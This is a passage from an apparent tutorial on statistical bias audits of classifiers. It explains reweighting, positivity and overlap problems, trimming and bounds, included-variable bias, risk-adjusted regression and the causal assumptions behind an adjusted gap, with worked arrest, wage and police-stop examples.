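Zhao and Percival proved that the weights always have the form of odds from a logistic regression on the listed features, although the method seems to involve no model. They also proved that the resulting average is doubly robust, meaning that it is right in large samples if either the log-odds of group membership or the average event among non-protected people is a linear function of those features. The second condition is enough because if two groups have the same average features, any linear function of the features has the same average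 in both.

The guarantee covers only the quantities the auditor lists. Suppose an analyst in the wealth example requires only that average earnings match. Entropy balancing then gives the three levels of white households 78.8%, 17.4% and 3.8% of the weight. Their average earnings are exactly $30,000, as among black households, but the estimated wealth is about $45,500 instead of $37,500. The richest white households, with 3.8% of the weight, account for a quarter of the estimated wealth.

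For a bias audit, the list should therefore include the conditioning variable and its combinations with the covariates. An auditor running Conditional Bias Scan would still need an outcome model to produce individual expectations, but could fit it with these weights in step 3. Sometimes no positive weights satisfy all the conditions, for example when the protected group's average age is higher than the age of the oldest person in the other group. The calculation then has no solution, so the auditor at least learns of the problem.

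## What if some protected people have no counterparts in the other group?

Reweighting needs *positivity*: every kind of protected person must have counterparts in the other group. In terms of the propensity score, this means

$$e(x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ found in the protected group}$$

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity* that an average over everyone also requires every score to be above 0. An audit of the protected group doesn't require this, because people with a score of 0 are of a kind found only outside the group, and their weight is 0/(1−0), or 0. White households earning $100,000 dropped out of the wealth example for this reason, which didn't harm the estimate.

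If the audit conditions on a variable, counterparts must also share its value. For example, comparing false positive rates requires non-protected people who have the same covariates and were not later arrested.

### Gaps that more data would and wouldn't fill

Some gaps are structural, meaning no counterpart could exist. If the protected group is women and one covariate is time spent in a women's prison, no man can match the women who have served time there. Other gaps arise by chance. A sample of 600 non-protected people may include no 70-year-old with four convictions, even though the population it was drawn from does.

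*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ATT is still well defined when the gap is due to chance, though the estimate may be very imprecise, but that no amount of data can identify the ATT when the gap is structural. *A First Course in Causal Inference* adds that it is philosophically difficult even to think about how such people would have fared in the other group.

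An auditor has to use knowledge of the subject to tell the two apart, because Liu and colleagues know of no formal test. The estimated scores may not help either. In one of the tutorial's examples, they studied 196 transgender women in South Africa to estimate how a history of sex work affects HIV status. They suspected a structural gap, because some women's circumstances might make sex work nearly impossible. But their logistic regression produced no extreme scores, and a cutoff meant to exclude such women left the effective sample size unchanged.

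A logistic regression normally gives scores strictly between 0 and 1, so every non-protected person gets a finite weight even when a gap is structural. An auditor should therefore also count the non-protected people with each important combination of attributes.

### How a few people come to carry the estimate

Scores close to 1 also cause trouble, because the weight grows faster and faster:

| Propensity score | Weight |
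|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the weight by 4%, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it. Small errors in the propensity model therefore matter most for the people with the largest weights.

Suppose an audit has 1,000 non-protected people, of whom 990 have a propensity score of 0.2 and 10 have a score of 0.99. Those 10 people carry 80% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 16. Changing the classifier's recommendation for one of them would move the null expectation by 8 percentage points.

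The confidence interval may not fully reflect this problem. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 2,000 people with poor overlap between the groups. Even with a correct propensity model, the 95% intervals for the ATT contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

### How an outcome model hides the problem

When an auditor uses weights alone, a missing category is easy to notice because it contains nobody to weight. The gap is harder to see with an outcome model, which produces a prediction for any combination of attributes.

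Suppose that everyone with a prior record in the arrest example has one conviction. The data now also include 50 protected people with two convictions, of whom the classifier flagged 40, and no non-protected person has two. The protected group's flag rate becomes 220 out of 450, or 48.9%. Here are two outcome models that an auditor might fit to the non-protected people:

| How the model treats convictions | Expected flag rate with two convictions | Null expectation, whole group | Adjusted gap, whole group | Apparent gap, the 50 people |
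|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a number | 90% | 45.6% | 3.3 points | −10 points |
| As a yes/no attribute | 50% | 41.1% | 7.8 points | 30 points |

Both models fit the non-protected people perfectly, predicting 10% for those without a record and 50% for those with one. They disagree only about people with two convictions, so no check on non-protected people can show which model is right. This is an especially serious problem for the subgroup search in Conditional Bias Scan. Under the first model, the classifier would seem to favor the 50 people, while under the second it would seem to have a large bias against them.

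Most members of a protected group can lack counterparts. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (Strittmatter and Wunsch, 2021) uses pay records covering almost a third of all employees in Switzerland. Even in a dataset this large, 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector had no comparable man on at least one recorded attribute. For these women, a standard Oaxaca-Blinder regression has to extrapolate.

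When Strittmatter and Wunsch kept only people with counterparts, their estimates of the unexplained pay gap fell by between 6% and 50%. Part of the fall may come from removing bad extrapolations. But the new estimates also cover fewer women, and the gap may be larger for those left out, so the smaller estimates aren't necessarily better for measuring the gap for all women.

### Bounding the null expectation

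The auditor does know one thing about the 50 people without using a model, which is that their expected flag rate lies between 0 and 1. If u is the share of protected people without counterparts, and m is the null expectation for the rest, then

$$(1-u)\,m \;\le\; \text{null expectation} \;\le\; (1-u)\,m+u$$

Here m is 40% and u is 50/450, or 11.1%. The 400 people with counterparts would be expected to receive 160 flags, and the other 50 could receive between 0 and 50. The null expectation is therefore between 160 and 210 flags out of 450, or 35.6% to 46.7%, which puts the adjusted gap between 2.2 and 13.3 points.

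Leaving chance aside, the classifier flags the protected group more often than expected, whichever value in this range is true. If it had flagged only 20 of the 50, the lower bound would have been −2.2 points, and this conclusion wouldn't hold.

An auditor can narrow the range with an assumption that readers can judge. If the classifier would flag non-protected people with two convictions at least as often as those with one, the expected flag rate for the 50 people is at least 50%. The gap is then between 2.2 and 7.8 points.

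### Which people each remedy leaves out

Other remedies give a single number by changing who is in the comparison, or how closely people have to match:

| Remedy | What happens to the 50 people | Protected rate | Reference rate | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim only the non-protected group | They stay in the protected rate | 48.9% | 40% | 8.9 points |
| Trim both groups | They drop out | 45% | 40% | 5.0 points |
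| Overlap weights | They get a weight of 0 | 38.4% | 34% | 4.4 points |
| Coarser covariates | They count as having one conviction | 48.9% | 41.1% | 7.8 points |
| Bounds | They get every possible expectation | 48.9% | 35.6% to 46.7% | 2.2 to 13.3 points |

*Trimming* removes people whose scores are above a cutoff such as 0.9. Researchers disagree about whether to remove them from both groups. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) limits the analysis to people below the cutoff in both groups, because protected people with scores near 1 have no similar people in the other group. Liu and colleagues' 2023 article instead trims only the untreated group, which in an audit is the non-protected group.

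Trimming both groups is better for an audit. In the first row of the table, the reference group contains nobody with two convictions, but the protected rate still includes the 50 people who have them. This in effect compares those 50 people with an expected rate of 40%, the average for everyone else, although the expected rate for people with even one conviction is 50%. The 5-point gap in the second row comes from a fair comparison, but it covers only 400 of the 450 protected people, which the auditor has to report.

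*Capping* limits large weights instead of removing the people who have them. It makes the estimate more stable, but the groups no longer match. In the Florida death penalty data, the nine white defendants with black victims each had a weight of 11.4. With a cap of 9, cases with black victims would make up 56% of the reference group, compared with 62% of the black defendants' cases. The adjusted gap would fall from 5.5 points to 4.7. Capping doesn't help with the 50 people in the arrest example, because the other group has no one in their category whose weight could be capped.

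Overlap weights need no cutoff because they reduce people's influence gradually as their scores approach 0 or 1. This also changes how much the other 400 protected people count. Liu and colleagues' 2023 article proposes a version meant to stay closer to the ATT. This version leaves the protected group as it is and gives each non-protected person a weight of e², which cannot exceed 1.

This version's weights don't match the groups even when everyone has counterparts, which is a serious drawback for an audit. In the original arrest example, they give a reference rate of 42.7% instead of 40%. A classifier that flagged people with the same record at the same rate in both groups would therefore seem to favor the protected group by 2.7 points.

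Liu and colleagues' tutorial suggests overlap weights when many people have extreme scores, and trimming or capping when only a few do. In the tutorial's simulations, these methods also had better confidence intervals than the ATT when the propensity model was correct. But the simulations evaluated each method on its own target population, so the results don't show that any of them recovers the gap for the whole protected group. The tutorial also warns against running several analyses and choosing one afterwards, so an auditor should choose the remedy and any cutoff before seeing the adjusted gap.

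Using coarser covariates keeps everyone in the audit. In the example, the auditor would treat people with one conviction and people with two as alike, which gives the same 7.8 points as the outcome model with the yes/no attribute. Merging values is reasonable when they differ little, such as ages 34 and 35. It is probably not reasonable here, because a second conviction may be a good reason for the classifier to predict higher risk.

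### Reporting unmatched people separately

Ñopo (2008), in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, avoids both dropping people and inventing an expectation for them. The method splits the raw gap into four parts, two of which are the explained and unexplained parts among people with counterparts. The other two show how people without counterparts affect each group's average:

$$\text{raw gap} = \text{unexplained} + \text{explained} + u_1(\bar I_1^{\,\text{out}}-\bar I_1^{\,\text{in}}) - u_0(\bar I_0^{\,\text{out}}-\bar I_0^{\,\text{in}})$$

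Here $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the shares of the protected and non-protected groups without counterparts. The "out" averages are for people without counterparts, and the "in" averages are for people with them. In the example, the raw gap is now 48.9% − 23.3%, or 25.6 points. Of these, 5 are unexplained, 16.7 are explained by prior records, and 50/450 × (80% − 45%), or 3.9, come from the 50 people with two convictions. The last part, which depends on $u_0$, is zero because every non-protected person has counterparts.

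The auditor can't tell how much of the 3.9 points is bias. The classifier might flag anyone with two convictions 80% of the time, or it might flag only protected people at that rate. Djurdjevic and Radyakin (2005), who applied a matching method to Swiss wages, interpret differences of this kind as a form of discrimination, because women face barriers to acquiring some of the characteristics that men have. The same could be true in an audit if, say, the police made protected people more likely to have a second conviction. That is a reason to report this part of the gap, but it doesn't show that the classifier caused it.

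For most audits, it is best to report the adjusted gap for people with counterparts, describe everyone else separately, and give bounds on the gap for the whole group. Readers can then see the best-supported comparison and how uncertain the gap remains for the whole group.

### Why richer covariates make overlap worse

Lambin and Palikot (2026) had few problems with overlap in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, a study of ethnic minority drivers on BlaBlaCar, a ridesharing platform where French passengers choose their drivers. About 14% of the listings came from minority drivers, and the most common propensity scores were near 0.20 for minority drivers and 0.10 for others. A score of 0.10 gives a weight of only 0.11, and few people had much larger weights than the rest.

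New minority drivers earned €0.620 less per listing than comparable drivers by the ATT and €0.612 less with overlap weights, so the choice of target population made little difference. Lambin and Palikot also excluded drivers with propensity scores below 0.05 or above 0.95. The lower cutoff was unnecessary for the ATT because minority drivers with very low scores are the easiest to match.

Overlap was good because the covariates, such as the driver's age, the car's value and the length of the trip, revealed little about ethnicity. Auditors often want many more covariates, because each addition makes it less likely that the groups differ in something unrecorded. But *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding covariates also makes positivity harder to satisfy.

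Suppose there are ten attributes, independent within each group, and each is present in 60% of protected people and 40% of others. Each attribute alone only weakly predicts group membership, but among 1,000 protected people, about six will have all ten. Among 1,000 others, the expected number is 0.1, so those six will probably have no exact counterpart. In the Swiss pay data, the strictest matching rule divided 1.1 million private-sector employees into as many as 844,100 categories.

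D'Amour and colleagues' main theorem shows that positivity becomes a stronger assumption as the number of attributes grows. Suppose the groups are equal in size, their attributes are uncorrelated within each group, and nobody's propensity score exceeds 0.9. With 100 attributes, an adaptation of the theorem implies that the groups' averages can differ by at most 0.28 standard deviations on a typical attribute. With 1,000 attributes, the limit is 0.09. If the groups differ by more than the limit, some people must have scores above 0.9.

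They also derive a limit on how many people trimming can keep. If the best possible guess of people's group from their covariates is right 98% of the time, at most 20% of people can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. For people in this range, the guess is wrong at least 10% of the time, so if they made up more than 20% of the population, the guess would be wrong more than 2% of the time overall.

A similar argument applies to an audit, which needs only the upper cutoff. At scores up to 0.9, there are at most nine protected people for each wrong guess, so the protected people kept after trimming make up at most 18% of the whole sample. If half the sample is protected, that is at most 36% of the protected group.

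Since trimming can have such serious drawbacks, D'Amour and colleagues suggest instead removing information about membership from the covariates when it isn't needed for ignorability. An attribute that predicts membership but is otherwise unrelated to the event makes overlap worse without making the comparison fairer. They also note that a weaker overlap condition is enough if the event depends on the covariates only through some simpler summary. For example, if the auditor knows that the classifier ignores the type of conviction, people with different types of conviction can be counterparts in an audit of its predictions.

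### Why close proxies are the hardest case

A single attribute can cause the same problem if it nearly determines group membership. On BlaBlaCar, passengers could see each driver's name and photo, which Lambin and Palikot used to identify ethnicity. If they had also included them as covariates, most propensity scores would have been close to 0 or 1, and few minority drivers would have had counterparts.

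Pfohl and colleagues show that adjustment can then be misleading. When the covariates nearly reveal group membership, holding them fixed seems to explain any difference in a model's performance between the groups, whatever caused it. Because their benchmark includes the protected group itself, the measured gap in a category with propensity score e is the true gap multiplied by 1−e.

For example, suppose 99% of a neighborhood's residents are protected, and the classifier flags 60% of them and 20% of the other residents. The reference rate for the whole neighborhood is 59.6%, so a 40-point gap appears as 0.4 points. Inverse-odds weights would give the right reference rate, 20%, but an auditor would have to estimate it from one non-protected resident for every 99 protected ones. To find 100 non-protected residents, the auditor would need data on about 10,000 people from neighborhoods like this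 one.

None of the remedies works well here. Trimming drops the residents of the most segregated neighborhoods, who may be the most exposed to bias. If 80% of the protected group lives in places with no counterparts, the bounds are 80 points wide. Using a coarser covariate, such as the city instead of the neighborhood, largely removes the adjustment for the proxy, and an auditor would have to justify that on other grounds.

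If a proxy completely determines group membership, records of real people can't show whether the classifier responds to group membership or only to the proxy. An auditor who can query the classifier can still change the proxy in a record, but that tests only the classifier's predictions, not people's outcomes.

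## Which attributes should be held equal?

When the classifier in the arrest example also uses people's addresses, the gap is 21.7 points if the auditor holds nothing equal, 5 points if they hold prior record equal, and zero if they hold both prior record and district equal. All three figures are correct, so whether this audit finds bias depends on which attributes the auditor puts in X. Adding an attribute can correct an unfair comparison, but it can also hide the disparity the auditor is looking for.

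### How a covariate can hide a disparity

The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this second problem *included-variable bias*. One of his examples is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case about a company that promoted only employees with a high school diploma. Far fewer black than white employees had one. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motives. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) quotes Ayres's point that controlling for the diploma "would likely have reduced the racial disparity in the hiring rates". That reduction would not be evidence in the company's favor, because the employees were challenging the diploma requirement itself.

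Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues model the case in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Half the employees are black, half have a diploma, and the correlation between being black and having a diploma is ρ. Experience, E, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to race or education. Employees with a diploma are promoted with probability E, and those without one are never promoted. The gap in promotion rates between black and white employees is zero when experience and education are both held equal, but averages ρ/2 when only experience is.

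If 30% of black employees and 70% of white employees have a diploma, ρ is −0.4. The company promotes 15% of black employees and 35% of white employees, a gap of −20 points. Since experience is the only attribute that is relevant to the job, the company would have to justify the −20-point gap.

The same mistake can hide deliberate discrimination. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages to people in minority neighborhoods. An analyst who compared black and white applicants from the same neighborhood would find no discrimination, because the lenders discriminated by neighborhood.

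The diploma is an easy case because it had little bearing on the job. Prior record in the arrest example is harder, because it may predict later arrests well and also be a product of biased policing, in which case the classifier passes on that bias. Whether the classifier's operator should be held responsible for that is a moral and legal question. The auditor can report the gap both with and without holding the disputed attribute equal, and explain the assumptions behind each figure.

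The choice of attributes can determine whether an analysis finds a disparity. Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats* describes a lending analysis in which Ayres removed disputed control variables. The t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) for the Hispanic disparity rose from 1.54 to 7.62. Researchers usually treat values above about 2 as statistically significant. Ayres also proposed a compromise called capped coefficients, which keeps a disputed variable but limits how much it can affect the result. Jung and colleagues object that any particular limit is hard to defend.

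### Holding only risk equal

Jung and colleagues' own remedy is *risk-adjusted regression*. The analyst first uses all the recorded attributes to estimate each person's risk, μ, which is the probability of the outcome that the decision is meant to predict. The analyst then compares decisions among people with the same estimated risk:

$$\Pr(\text{decision}=1)=\text{logit}^{-1}\big(\theta_A+g(\mu)\big)$$

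Here $\text{logit}^{-1}$ converts log-odds to a probability, g is a flexible curve, and $\theta_A$ is the difference between groups that remains at equal risk. An attribute affects the comparison only to the extent that it helps predict the outcome. An auditor can do the same with weights by calculating the propensity score from μ instead of X, so that the reweighted group matches the protected group on risk alone.

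Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a person they have stopped if they believe the person is armed. They frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians.

| What the analyst holds equal | Odds of a frisk, compared with white pedestrians |
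|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times |
| All attributes recorded before the frisk, except hair and eye color | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |
| Estimated risk, police precinct and type of location | 2.0 times (black), 1.6 times (Hispanic) |

Holding every attribute equal gives the smallest disparity because the attributes include some, such as "furtive movements", that officers recorded more often for some races but that are weak predictors of whether someone is armed. Holding risk equal gives a larger disparity than holding nothing equal because the white pedestrians were the most likely to be armed, at an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians.

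Jung and colleagues used these stops to simulate frisk decisions that did not use race. The decisions still depended on attributes correlated with race but unrelated to risk, so the true odds of being frisked at equal risk were 1.6 times as high for black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these figures almost exactly. The regression on all attributes found about the same frisk rate for every race. This correctly indicates that officers did not use race, but it misses the disparity that their other criteria created.

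A single number can also hide differences in opposite directions. In the real data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk black pedestrians, but the order was reversed at high risk. Which group seems worse off therefore depends on how the analyst averages over risk.

### Why the outcome has to be sound

Risk adjustment is only as good as the outcome it predicts. In the version of the arrest example with the heavily policed district, suppose that 60% of people with a record and 30% of people without one commit another crime, regardless of district or group. Police catch 80% of offenders in the heavily policed district and 40% elsewhere.

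| | Chance of a new crime | Chance of a new arrest | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, in the district | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| Record, elsewhere | 60% | 24% | 40% |
| No record, in the district | 30% | 24% | 40% |
| No record, elsewhere | 30% | 12% | 0% |

People with the same chance of arrest are flagged at the same rate, so an auditor who holds arrest risk equal finds no gap. But an auditor who could hold the risk of committing a new crime equal would find the 5-point gap again, because living in the district doesn't make anyone more likely to offend. The classifier predicts arrests well, but arrests are a distorted measure of crime, and no adjustment based on arrest data alone would reveal the distortion.

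Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) say in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that the approach also needs a way to measure whether a decision succeeded. Courts can check whether a released defendant later broke the terms of release, but what counts as a successful college admission is much less clear. In many settings, the outcome is also known only for some people, such as pedestrians whom officers frisked, so estimating the risk for everyone else requires assuming that they don't differ from those people in important ways that went unrecorded.

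Auditors must also decide whether the risk model should include group membership. Jung and colleagues include it, noting that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a model that omits sex would overestimate women's risk. Grossman and colleagues warn that including it could mask discrimination by a decision-maker who uses the group as a proxy for risk.

### When a comparison of scores cannot fail

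Included-variable bias reaches its limit when the auditor holds equal every attribute that the classifier uses. If the score depends on X alone, then

$$P\perp A\mid X \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\perp A\mid (Y,X)$$

both hold automatically. The second is the separation criterion with all the covariates held equal. The auditor would learn nothing from either comparison. A classifier that got the arrest example backwards, flagging everyone without a record and nobody with one, would pass both.

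Comparisons that use outcomes can still be informative, but some of them describe the population more than the classifier:

| What the auditor compares | What the auditor holds equal | Can the result depend on the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Score | X | No, the gap is always zero |
| Score | X and the outcome | No, the gap is always zero |
| Outcome | X and the score | No, the gap is the same as at equal X alone |
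| Outcome | Score alone | Yes |
| Score | Outcome alone | Yes |

The third row is the sufficiency criterion with all covariates held equal. Suppose police later arrest 60% of protected people with a record and 40% of other people with a record. A classifier that uses only records must give both groups the same score. If that score is 52%, the average for everyone with a record, it is 8 points too low for protected people and 12 points too high for the others. The auditor finds a 20-point gap in outcomes at equal X, which shows that the score is wrong for at least one group.

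But the auditor would find the same 20 points if the classifier gave everyone with a record a score of 90%. To tell these classifiers apart, the auditor has to compare scores with actual outcome rates within each group. The last two rows of the table also depend on how the classifier combines the attributes, though differences in those rows can come from the make-up of the groups.

A recent audit of language models shows how much a comparison at equal inputs can miss. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, gave four models pairs of simulated patients and asked which patient in each pair to treat first. The models never saw the patients' group, but some fields had different typical values in the two groups. Wu and Xiao then replaced one patient's values in those fields with the values the patient would have had in the other group.

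Replacing fields that had no relation to the patient's risk still changed the models' probability of choosing that patient by about 21 to 29 percentage points, with twelve fields and eighty labeled examples in the prompt. An ordinary statistical model fitted to the same examples showed no change on average. An auditor who held all twelve fields equal would have found no gap between the groups, because the models had no other information about them.

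The language models' reliance on the fields also barely changed when Wu and Xiao made the fields more predictive, while the statistical model's reliance rose from zero to 23 points. The result doesn't extend to every kind of field. In a test with real hospital records, changing a patient's insurer and admission source to values typical of another racial group had almost no average effect on the one model for which they report this test in detail.

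### What can explain a difference in performance

Auditors often compare a model's accuracy or error rates between groups instead of its average score. Pfohl and colleagues ask when the auditor can attribute a difference of this kind to the make-up of the groups. They hold a variable V equal by weighting everyone by the probability of membership, Pr(A=a | V). If $m_i$ measures how well the model did for person i, the adjusted difference for a group of $n_a$ people is

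$$T_a=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a}m_i\;-\;\frac{\sum_i \Pr(A=a\mid V_i)\,m_i}{\sum_i \Pr(A=a\mid V_i)}$$

The first term is the model's performance on the group, and the second is its performance on the whole population after weighting to match the group on V. If the two are equal for every measure of performance, V explains the difference.

Which variable to hold equal depends on how the groups differ. Under *covariate shift*, people with the same covariates have the same chance of the outcome in every group, but some covariates are more common in one group. Under *label shift*, people with the same outcome have the same mix of covariates, but the outcome is more common in one group, as when a disease causes the same symptoms in everyone but affects one group more often. The groups can also differ in other ways, for instance if the disease causes different symptoms in each.

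This is what Pfohl and colleagues derive for each case:

| How the groups differ | Model without the group label | Best possible model with the group label |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Covariates explain the difference; so does the score, if the model is the best possible | Covariates or score |
| Label shift | Outcome | Score |
| Other differences | None of the three | Score |

The best possible model predicts the exact outcome rate for people with each combination of inputs. In the right-hand column, the score always explains the difference because a score of 30% from such a model means a 30% chance of the outcome in every group. If a model that uses the group label is not the best possible, none of the three variables is guaranteed to explain the difference, because the model's errors can depend directly on the group.

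Pfohl and colleagues checked the table with seven simulated populations of 70,000 people each, training models on 50,000 and testing them on the rest. The results generally matched. For models without the group label, holding the covariates equal removed the difference in performance only under covariate shift or when the covariates nearly revealed a person's group. Holding the outcome equal removed the difference only under label shift, and only for models without the group label.

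They also simulated populations in which some people were missing from the data. In one version, the data included 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of people with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. People with a true risk of 40% would then have an apparent risk of about 29% in the first group and 17% in the second. A model could fit these data perfectly and still underestimate risk, more severely for the second group, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

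A test on real people used census records from California to predict whether a worker earned over $50,000 and whether someone with a low income had public health insurance. The income task covered about 950,000 people and the insurance task about 729,000. The share earning over $50,000 ranged from 20% of Hispanic workers to 50% of white workers. Among people with low incomes, the share with public insurance ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of black people.

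In the income task, the covariates (such as occupation, education and working hours) explained much of the difference in performance between racial groups, and adding race as an input improved the model's predictions only slightly. In the insurance task, the covariates generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded attributes therefore seem to have different rates of public insurance depending on their race. This could reflect something missing from the records, so it isn't evidence of discrimination.

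The income models also had a problem with the smallest group, which combined Native American and Pacific Islander workers. When race wasn't an input, the same score corresponded to a different outcome rate in this group than in the whole population. Adding race didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the models may have fit this group poorly because it made up a small share of the data.

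Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poorly fitted model can pass these tests. Under covariate shift, any model without the group label passes when the auditor holds the covariates equal, however bad its predictions are. Holding the score equal has a similar weakness. If a lender scored applicants only by their neighborhood's average default rate, the scores could be accurate on average for both groups even while the lender turned away reliable borrowers in poor neighborhoods. They therefore recommend reporting each group's unadjusted performance alongside the adjusted results, and choosing V based on knowledge of how the data arose.

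### Do different base rates justify different error rates?

Even when an auditor knows why two groups have different error rates, people disagree about whether the reason justifies the difference. Grossman and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are a poor measure of discrimination. In their example, a judge decides which defendants to detain before trial. Each defendant has either a 10% or a 40% chance of violating the terms of release, and the judge can tell which. The judge detains everyone with a 40% chance and releases everyone else.

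| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants, all released | 70 | 60 |
| High-risk defendants, all detained | 30 | 40 |
| Would not violate if released | 81 | 78 |
| Of these, detained | 18 (22%) | 24 (31%) |

The judge treats everyone with the same risk alike, but the false positive rate is 9 points higher in the second group. To reduce that difference, the judge would have to detain some low-risk defendants or release some high-risk ones. Researchers call this the problem of *inframarginality*. Error rates depend both on where the threshold is and on how many people in each group are far above or below it.

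Grossman and colleagues quote the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who takes a more moderate position and treats unequal error rates as a reason to investigate further. They reply that a difference in overall decision rates already provides such a reason and is easier for courts to understand.

Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, accept that base rates matter but think that adjusting for risk treats too many disparities as justified. Suppose everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending, everyone in the other has a 49% chance, and a court classifies people above 50% as high-risk. The false positive rate is then 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. The difference in risk fully explains this disparity, but Menghani and colleagues argue that a 2-percentage-point difference can't justify it. If the risks were 99% and 1%, they would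 consider the same disparity justified.

Their criterion allows a group S to have a higher false positive rate (FPR) than everyone else, but only in proportion to its higher risk:

$$\text{FPR}(S)-\text{FPR}(\text{others})\;\le\;\lambda\,\big(p(S)-p(\text{others})\big)$$

Here p is the average risk among people who don't go on to have the outcome. The user chooses λ by adding the costs of a false positive and a false negative, then dividing by the cost assigned to unequal error rates. Setting λ to zero requires equal false positive rates, while a very large λ is close to risk adjustment. Applying the formula to the examples shows how much depends on this choice:

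| Example | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in average risk | Smallest λ that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of 99% and 1% | 100 points | 98 points | 1.02 |
| Grossman and colleagues' judge | 8.5 points | 2.6 points | 3.3 |
| Risks of 51% and 49% | 100 points | 2 points | 50 |

If someone considered all three costs equal, λ would be 2, and the judge's decisions would be unfair under the criterion. Someone who regards the judge as fair needs a λ of at least 3.3. The formula makes this disagreement precise but doesn't determine who is right about the costs.

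The dispute may matter less in practice than in these examples. Grossman and colleagues studied about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Officers chose to search 20% of the black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people. In most of the ten largest agencies, officers were more likely to search black and Hispanic people than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying contraband. A measure based on error rates gave broadly similar results, probably because the groups had similar risks in most places. The two measures gave different results for Hispanic drivers in the city of Fairfield, where the risks differed more.

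United States law offers another way to distinguish the judge's case from the 51% case. Grossman and colleagues explain that even if a policy with unequal effects serves a legitimate aim, a plaintiff can win by showing that another workable policy would serve that aim equally well with a smaller disparity. In the 51% case, raising the threshold to 52% would treat both groups alike and increase the first group's error rate only from 49% to 51%. The new threshold narrowly fails a strict requirement to serve the aim equally well, but it removes the disparity with little harm. The judge could remove the disparity with a single threshold only by releasing people with a 40% risk or detaining people with a 10% risk, which would do much more harm.

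Grossman and colleagues looked for such alternatives in the California data. For most of the ten largest agencies, they found a simple points-based rule that they estimated would recover at least as much contraband with no more searches and smaller racial disparities. An auditor with a classifier's scores and the later outcomes could test alternative thresholds in a similar way.

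## What if the data leave out something that matters?

An auditor who doesn't have people's addresses can't trace the 5-point gap in the arrest example to the heavily policed district. To call the gap an effect of group membership, the auditor has to assume that no factor like address is missing from the data.

This is the ignorability assumption, which for the ATT is

$$I(0) \perp A \mid X$$

Among people with the same covariates, the result a person would get outside the protected group must be unrelated to the group they actually belong to. (If the audit has a conditioning variable, C joins X after the bar.)

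The data can't confirm ignorability because nobody observes I(0) for a protected person. Suppose the classifier flags 56% of protected people with a record and 50% of unprotected people with a record. If the protected people had not been protected, it might have flagged 50% of them, in which case membership accounts for the 6-point difference. It might also still have flagged 56% of them because of something the auditor didn't record, in which case membership accounts for none of the difference. Both possibilities produce the same table, however many people it covers. Without ignorability, the adjusted gap still accurately describes the difference in flag rates, but it isn't evidence of what causes that difference.

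*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) gives a medical example of how misleading results can be when something important is left out. In 1990, a review of observational studies concluded that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomized trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who received beta carotene than among men who didn't. The most likely explanation is that people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with, and the earlier studies hadn't fully adjusted for this.

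### How an omitted attribute creates or hides a gap

Suppose the data leave out a yes/no attribute U. Among people with covariates x, the resulting error in the adjusted gap is

$$\big[\Pr(U{=}1\mid x,A{=}1)-\Pr(U{=}1\mid x,A{=}0)\big]\times\big[\mathbb{E}(I\mid x,U{=}1,A{=}0)-\mathbb{E}(I\mid x,U{=}0,A{=}0)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much more common the attribute is in the protected group, and the second is how much it raises the event rate. Here are two attributes that an audit of the arrest classifier might leave out, for people with a prior record:

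| Omitted attribute | Share of protected people | Share of others | Flag rate with and without it | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the heavily policed district | 40% | 25% | 80% and 40% | +6 points |
| Record includes a violent offense | 10% | 25% | 80% and 40% | −6 points |

The first attribute creates a 6-point gap between groups that the classifier treats identically. The second attribute can hide a gap of that size, because if the classifier flagged 50% of each group, the gap would appear to be zero even though the classifier would be flagging protected people 6 points more often than others with the same type of record.

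An omitted attribute does no harm if either bracket is zero. This helps an auditor who compares predictions, because only the classifier's inputs can affect its score. The auditor can check the list of inputs for any that are missing from X. An auditor who compares outcomes has no such list, since almost anything in a person's life might affect whether police arrest them.

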